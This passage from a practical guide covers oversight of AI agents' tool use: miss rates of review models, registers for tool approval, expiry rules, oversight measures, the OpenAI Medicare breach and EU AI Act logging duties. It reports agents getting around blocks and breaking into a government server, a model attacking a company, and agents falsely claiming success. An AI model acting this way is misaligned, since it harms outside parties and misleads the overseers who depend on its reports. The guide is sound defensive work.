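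At those rates, the quick check alone would raise about 1,020 false alarms a month on the broker's 12,000 calls, and the two checks together would raise about 48. If ten of the calls were harmful, the two checks would catch about eight of them. One person could review the resulting 56 or so flags, of which about one in seven would be genuine.

The 17% is uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to code), and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. A log that records each approval should reduce this kind of error, because the reviewing model can check for the approval there.

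Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study, commissioned by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that a tired person reading a log will catch nearly everything.

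Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the agent's permission and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. The testers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode lets some actions through without having the model check them, such as edits to files inside the project. Among the kinds of action that the model does check, it still missed 70.3% of those that went beyond the agent's permission.

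| Test | Problems missed | Harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check, staff's real calls | 6.6% of 52 | 8.5% of 10,000 |
| Both checks, staff's real calls | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Auto mode, planted commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not given |
| Paid testers, same planted commands | 86.4% of 1,053 | Not given |
| Auto mode, unclear permissions | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

One product missed between 11% and 81% of problems, depending on which problems the testers chose. A vendor's miss rate therefore poorly predicts the rate at another office, which has to measure it on its own tool calls.

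Results also vary with the question the model is asked. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) compared several models' verdicts on agent transcripts with those of human graders. The models broadly agreed with people, but when Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for tool failures, its verdicts were about as informative as guesses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a catch rate of one in five for a model that judged a transaction agent in live use. That figure is provisional because the human labelling needed for a calibrated estimate had not yet been done.

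### Judging calls and effects first

An agent's explanation of its actions can mislead a reviewing model, so the reviewer should judge the calls and their effects before it sees the explanation.

Auto mode follows a strict version of this rule. Its model receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's comments or the results of the calls. When Anthropic added the comments and results, the model did worse on the test of overreaching actions. With only the calls, it missed the fewest problems but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The reviewer should therefore see the user's request from the start.

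Someone reviewing a log afterwards can also check what the calls did, which auto mode can't. If the broker's agent reports refunding a customer, the reviewer can check the payment system to see whether the money moved. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claimed success when the system's recorded state contradicted them. In one benchmark, the rate of these false claims was 44% to 52% in settings without an independent check on the agent's actions, and 3% in settings with one.

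The explanation is still worth reading afterwards. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model stated in its reasoning that it had attacked a real company. Anthropic later tested one of its monitors on the transcript and concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident without this statement.

### Whether review at this scale costs too much

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Srikumar and Nguyen argue that mature systems for monitoring large numbers of agents don't exist yet. They give the example of a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories, where recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call would make storage and processing impractical. Checking everything with a model in real time is also expensive, and they cite an Anthropic system that raised running costs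 by over 20%. People then have to review the flags. Cybersecurity analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, and 71% report burnout.

Storage is the weakest part of this argument if the bank records only tool calls. If its agents make a million calls a day and each record, including the call's arguments and result, takes 10 kilobytes, a year of records takes about 3.7 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Reasoning steps and full model inputs take far more space, partly because each new input usually repeats the conversation so far.

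The two-stage method largely answers the point about the cost of computing. If a model's review cost one cent per transcript, reviewing all 481 million would have cost $4.8 million, while reviewing only the 9.2 million selected by the cheap scan would have cost $92,000. One cent is too low for runs of 10 hours or more, such as the seven break-ins, but the ratio is still about 52 to 1 if the selected transcripts are about as long as the rest. Srikumar and Nguyen themselves mention that Anthropic cut the extra cost of its real-time system from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one on the small share that looks risky.

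A model can read a very large log even without a cheap first stage. Anthropic discovered that a setting had switched off both its biological-weapons filters and the logging of their warnings for contractors, who had exchanged about 133 million messages with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. According to ai.rud.is, all but 62 came from deliberate safety testing, and none of the 62 showed worrying misuse. A person can read 62 transcripts in a few days, but a short list of flags doesn't show how many cases the model missed. A bank would also pay more to use the model than the AI company that owns it.

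The point about tired analysts is the strongest. A cheap first stage reduces the number of false alarms, but 9,200 is still a lot to read, and deciding whether the bank's agent treated an applicant unfairly takes much longer than five minutes. One solution is to set a fixed number of cases to review. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents passes about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. A bank could do the same by sorting its flags by possible harm and reading the top 50, as long as it also counts the unread flags so that it can tell a growing backlog from a month with few flags.

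Each stage also misses some problems. If a lightweight scan forwards 95% of the real problems to the model and the model catches 83% of those, the two together catch 79%. The problems the scan misses are harder to notice, because no one reviews those records unless someone samples them.

Srikumar and Nguyen sensibly recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily. They also recommend sampling, as network engineers do when they log one packet in 1,000. Sampling is a fine way to choose which records to read, but keeping only the sampled records is risky. If the broker had logged one call in 1,000, it would have had about a 1% chance of recording any of the 12 times its customer-data export ran in September. Keeping all the records and reading only some costs little more, and it lets someone go back through them when a problem turns up, as Anthropic did in July.

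The bank's records are spread across companies that don't share them, such as the model vendor and the operators of remote tools. No search method, including a two-stage search, can cover records that the bank doesn't hold, so the bank has to secure access to them in its contracts before an incident gives the other companies a reason to refuse.

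## Acting on findings and showing that oversight works

A list of flagged tools is only useful if somebody decides what to do about each one. The office usually knows little about a forgotten tool. Deleting it may break a job that people need, but leaving it on while staff ask about it may let it keep sending data out.

### What to do with a flagged tool

Four steps work in most cases:

1. Preserve the records. Pause the scheduled deletion of the tool's call records, and copy them to another place along with the tool's definition, its settings and the page that shows who authorised it.
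2. Suspend the tool or its credential in a way that somebody can reverse within minutes.
3. Look for the people and jobs that depend on it.
4. Remove the tool, renew it with an owner and an expiry date, or open an investigation.

The insurance broker's customer-data export sent customer records to an outside company 12 times in September and has no owner except "Sales". The office manager saves the 12 call records with their full arguments, then blocks the export at the gateway.

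Blocking a tool at the gateway stops agents from using it through the gateway, but any other program with the token can still use the service until the office cancels the token. Cancelling it also disables every other tool that uses the same token. An office with shared tokens should therefore block the tool first, give the other tools their own tokens, and then cancel the shared token.

The refusal message should name a person to contact. The agent also reads this message and may look for another way to finish its task. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got around repeated blocks on an Australian government website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. After suspending a tool, the office should search the log for calls that reach the same destination through a browser, a shell or another tool.

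The log is also the quickest way to find what depends on the export, because the next calls in the same session often show what used the result. Some dependents can be found only by turning the export off and seeing what stops working, which administrators call a "scream test". The test has to last for a full cycle of the tool's work, so a few days are enough for a nightly job, but a monthly one needs about five weeks. A test held in spring would not reveal what depends on a tool that prepares tax statements each January.

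Suppose the salesperson who said she needed the export complains on the second day. The outside company prints the broker's renewal letters, and without the export no letters go out. She agrees to be the tool's owner, and the office manager renews it for three months. If nobody had complained, the office manager would have removed the tool. Removal includes cancelling its token and deleting its standing approvals, because an approval left behind may apply again if somebody reinstalls the tool. If some of the 12 calls had sent customer lists for reasons nobody could explain, the right choice would have been to investigate, with the tool suspended and everything else left untouched.

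Other orders carry different risks, and some of them are occasionally right.

| Order | What can go wrong | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Remove first | A needed job fails, and the tool's own log and settings may disappear with it | Almost never |
| Suspend, then preserve | Cancelling access may erase the page that shows who granted it | The tool is doing harm now |
| Find dependents, then suspend | The tool keeps running while people answer emails | One call can do little harm, and a stoppage would be expensive |
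| Preserve, suspend, find dependents | A needed job stops for a while | Most other cases |

For example, the broker's calendar sync can probably keep running for a few days while the office manager asks who relies on it. But a payments tool that is sending money to an unknown account has to be stopped immediately, even if no one has copied its records yet.

### Making an approval continuous

If the office renews the export for three months without writing down what it has approved, it repeats the original mistake. Most organisations keep poor records of such details. Ojewale and colleagues describe a bank whose records of a chatbot's approval are spread over configuration files, software logs and email threads when a customer complains months later. They propose recording scope conditions and any waivers with each approval.

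If those conditions are specific enough, a program can compare every call with them. Here is the new row for the export in the broker's register:

```yaml
tool: export_customers
server: letters.example.com
owner: amira@example.com
deputy: jon@example.com
purpose: print and post renewal letters
fields_allowed: [name, postal_address, renewal_date]
destinations: [letters.example.com]
expected_use: up to 15 calls a month
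definition_sha256: 91be…        # shortened here
approved_on: 2026-10-14
expires: 2027-01-14
```

Approval then becomes continuous, in that each call either fits these terms or starts a new review, and no person has to approve every call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues for a stricter version in which software checks the authority for each call when the agent makes it, instead of trusting a broad credential from the start. A gateway can check a destination or a list of fields, but it can't easily tell whether a call serves the purpose of printing renewal letters, so a person still has to read some of the calls.

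Five events should trigger a new review.

| Event | How the office notices | What happens until the review |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's definition changes | Its fingerprint no longer matches the register | Hold the calls if the tool can send, pay or delete |
| A new kind of argument or destination appears | The field or address is missing from the register | Hold the call |
| The owner leaves | A daily comparison with the staff list | The deputy takes over for two weeks |
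| Use goes far above the declared level | Calls exceed three times the expected number | Alert the owner |
| The approval expires | The date in the register | Suspend the tool |

The second trigger covers changes that don't affect the counts. If a call in November adds customers' dates of birth, the tool, the destination and the number of calls stay the same, but the new field isn't on the list. For email tools, the office also has to check the service's own record of recipients, because the hidden copies in the `postmark-mcp` case would have passed this test.

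Comparing a tool's calls with a declared level of use also reveals slow growth that a 30-day baseline misses. A tool whose calls grow by 1% a day passes three times its declared level after about 110 days. The factor of three is a matter of judgement and should be lower for a payments tool.

After the model changes or a tool is added, it is sensible to review again only the tools that can send, pay or delete, and any agent that has just gained the last missing element of the "lethal trifecta".

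With too many reviews, people would go back to clicking without reading. If four of the broker's 14 tools expire every three months and the other ten every year, the office has 26 renewals a year, or one every two weeks. If Elastic put all of its 300 or so servers on a three-month expiry, it would have about 23 renewals a week. Short expiry periods are best kept for tools whose calls can do serious harm.

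### Automatic expiry on phones and in the cloud

Since Android 11, Android phones have automatically withdrawn the permissions an app had asked for, such as access to the camera, if a person doesn't use the app for a few months. Google extended this to phones running Android 6 to 10 from December 2021 (Visontay and Jiang, 2021, *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*). By default, the reset applies only to apps built for Android 11 or later. From Android 12, the system also hibernates unused apps, which stops them from running in the background.

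Cloud providers mostly report unused access and leave customers to remove it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) checks for roles, keys, passwords and permissions that have not been used in the last 90 days, according to its *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*. It repeats the check every 24 hours and automatically closes a finding if the access is used again. AWS (2024) announced links for deleting unused keys and suggestions for narrower permissions, but a person still has to act on them.

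Both systems look for idle permissions, so they can miss a forgotten tool that is still running. The cloud report would miss the broker's calendar sync and a forgotten job that runs once a month. For most of the year, it would also list the tax-statement tool as unused, although the broker needs it.

Android's hibernation rule usefully distinguishes between kinds of use. According to Android Developers' *App hibernation*, an app that only runs its own scheduled jobs or sets alarms still hibernates, so a forgotten app that did this would lose its permissions. But if another app calls one of its components, that counts as use, even if no person is involved. An agent's tool is in much the same position as such a component, since other software calls it. If an office copied Android's rule exactly, an agent could keep a forgotten tool active indefinitely by calling it.

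With the call log, an office can apply a stricter rule that counts only calls in sessions a person started. A tool's approval then expires after three months without such a call, even if a timer still calls the tool often. This rule would also stop useful scheduled jobs, so they need an exemption with a named owner. Android similarly lets an app that syncs data in the background ask its user for an exemption. A simpler rule is to let every approval expire on a set date, regardless of use.

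Android is also a good model for suspending a tool. The Android Open Source Project designed hibernation to be reversible, so the app and its data stay on the phone, and the user gets a notification. When the user reopens the app, its old permissions and the jobs scheduled before hibernation don't return automatically. After lifting a suspension, the broker should therefore check that the tool's scheduled jobs have restarted.

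### Weekly, monthly and quarterly tasks

Some triggers depend on somebody looking, and people stop looking when nothing has gone wrong for a while, so a fixed schedule helps. These tasks are a starting point, and an office whose agents make payments will want to do some of them more often.

| When | One user | An organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Read the unsupervised calls that sent, paid or deleted something. Check that the log has entries for every day. | Review a fixed number of flags, the most harmful first, and count those left over. Look at tools that agents called for the first time. Compare tool owners with the list of leavers. |
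| Monthly | Make a test call. Open the connected apps page of each important account and remove what you don't recognise. | Match the register against the log. Read a random sample of calls that nobody flagged. Plant test calls, and compare the log with a bill or a sent-mail folder. |
| Quarterly | Go through all tools and standing approvals, and remove any you wouldn't approve today. | Ask owners to renew tools that are about to expire. Check the hash chain against the outside copy. Practise suspending and restoring one tool. Report the measures of oversight to management. |

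A single user should need about ten minutes a week. If time is short, the quarterly task is the most worth keeping, because it catches tools the user has stopped noticing.

In an organisation, different people should do the planting and the reviewing. The practice suspension is easy to skip, but without it many offices would discover only during an incident that the one person who can cancel a token is away.

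### Four measures of oversight

The number of reviews an office completes is weak evidence of whether the reviews work. Four other measures are more informative, but each can mislead in a different way.

If the office just counts records in which the field naming a person isn't blank, it will usually overstate the share of calls traceable to a person, because the count would include calls from a nightly job that runs under the office manager's name. The office would get a better estimate by drawing 50 random calls, tracing each to a person, and asking whether they recognise the work. If this succeeds for 46 calls, the estimate is 92%, and the true figure is probably between 81% and 98%. Besides traceability, Surapani and colleagues say that an agent's action should stay within what a person delegated and that people should be able to contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments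 that reliably achieve all three.

An owner should count as confirmed only if they are a named person who has answered since the last deadline. Nine of the broker's 14 tools had an owner in September, so at most 64% had a confirmed owner. The office should report a separate figure for tools that can send, pay or delete, and aim for 100% there, because an average over all tools hides gaps such as the broker's export, which was one of the five tools without an owner.

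The most direct measure of oversight is the share of test calls that reviewers detect. A colleague plants harmless calls, such as a scheduled email that sends invented customer data to an outside address the office controls. A call counts as detected only if somebody raises it as a problem, not if it merely appears in the log. If reviewers find 17 of 20, the rate is 85%, with a plausible range of 62% to 97%. Even if they find all 20, the true miss rate could be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three. Planted calls are often easier to find than real problems, especially when the person planting them wrote the rules, so some should look like ordinary work.

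Time to detection runs from the call until someone responsible learns of it, so it includes any time an alert sits unread. Calls that nobody finds have no detection time, so an office that notices only the most obvious problems can have an excellent median. Planted calls correct for this because the office knows how many it missed. It can report, for example, that reviewers found 17 of 20 within a day and never found the other three.

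### Detection and notification in the Medicare case

Detecting an incident quickly doesn't help the people affected if nobody tells them. An incident at OpenAI shows why an office should measure the time it takes to detect a problem separately from the time it then takes to notify those people.

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*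 uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. The intervals below use Australian time.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Breach, 19 June | OpenAI has documented it, by 12 August | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI has documented it | OpenAI emails Services Australia, 10 September | At least 29 days |
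| Email arrives | Staff first see it, 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Staff first see it | Website goes offline, 15 September | About 4 days |

OpenAI took at most 54 days to detect the breach and at least another 29 to send notification, for a total of 83. Tom's Hardware gives 84 days because it counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The split in the table is uncertain because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, and it may have known earlier.

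The two delays have different remedies. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". An alert on unsupervised calls that send instructions to outside servers might have caught it sooner, if somebody had read the alert. More monitoring would not have shortened the next 29 days, because the company already knew about the breach. That delay calls for a deadline and a person responsible for the decision. In the Philadelphia case, detection took 72 days, and Anthropic told the police nine days after that. Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that its chief executive had acknowledged the company's procedures were inadequate.

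Detection can be much faster. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. The cases aren't closely comparable, since the exposed data was Meta's own and OpenAI's agent had entered somebody else's system. But the difference makes it hard to defend 54 days as a normal delay for monitoring at scale.

Part of the delay was on the receiving side. OpenAI wrote to an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day and which also attracts hoaxes. Notification is complete only when someone who can act has read the message, so a sender should ask for an acknowledgement and telephone if none arrives the next day.

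Services Australia then confirmed the flaw, discussed what taking the website offline would affect, switched it off, and kept reviewing logs to check OpenAI's account. Checking what depends on a system before suspending it is the cautious order, but it left a reported flaw open for about four days, including a weekend. The choice is understandable because the agency rated the impact as low and the website holds statistics, though it would have been a poor one for a system with patients' records.

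The public learned of the incident on 23 September, when SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted the prime minister as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". An office can make such a statement, and later make it more definite, only if it still has the logs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the most specific legal duties on logs and monitoring, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, or as safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that helps the broker price a person's life or health insurance is probably high-risk, but Priya's calendar assistant is almost certainly not.

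The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. Five articles matter most here.

| Article | Binds | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
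| 26 | Deployers | Monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, report serious incidents, and keep the logs they control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 72 | Providers | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| 73 | Providers, sometimes deployers | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 on paper |

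The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the later dates of December 2027 for sensitive purposes and August 2028 for regulated products. It postponed the chapter that contains Articles 12, 19 and 26, but not the one that contains Articles 72 and 73. The widely used copy of the law at artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore still gives 2 August 2026 for *Article 73*.

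Articles 72 and 73 probably have little effect yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed chapter. The Omnibus also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new dates, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lawyer would need to judge whether a new model or an added tool significantly changes an agent's design, so an office that expects to keep changing its agents shouldn't count on the exemption.

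The European Commission's *Article 26* is the most relevant article for an office that uses agents. It requires a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

The six-month requirement applies to deployers' logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". If a vendor holds the only log, the deployer may have nothing to keep or show. Sam's manager asked after four months, so six months of logs would have covered the question. An ordinary office might delete the arguments of its tool calls after 90 days, so a high-risk agent needs its own, longer retention setting. Data protection law can change the period.

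Incident reports are due within two to fifteen days, depending on the type and severity of the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker. If a deployer can't reach the provider, the deployer takes over the provider's duty to report. Under the European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance, this can happen when the provider hasn't answered within 24 hours, according to Freshfields, another law firm. So before an incident, the broker would need the vendor's emergency contact and a person with authority to file the report. When one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the provider's reports generally go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

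Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many companies point to an organisational chart as proof. It recommends showing who the reviewer is, what they are allowed to decide, what prompts them to step in, whom they escalate to, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The broker's register and the record of its 20 planted calls would cover much of this.

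### Voluntary guidance from NIST and OWASP

Most offices that use agents have no high-risk system and can treat official guidance as a checklist. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is one example. Ojewale and colleagues cite its call for organisations to keep records that support oversight and investigation. The framework also recommends an inventory of AI systems, regular review after deployment and a plan for retiring systems safely. NIST first published it in January 2023, before MCP existed, so an office has to work out how these recommendations apply to individual tools and calls.

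OWASP's *MCP Top 10* is also voluntary, but it covers the subject more directly. The list includes unapproved servers, missing audit records and permissions that widen over time. It is useful for finding gaps in a new set-up. No authority checks whether an office follows either document, although a customer can make either binding by writing it into a contract.
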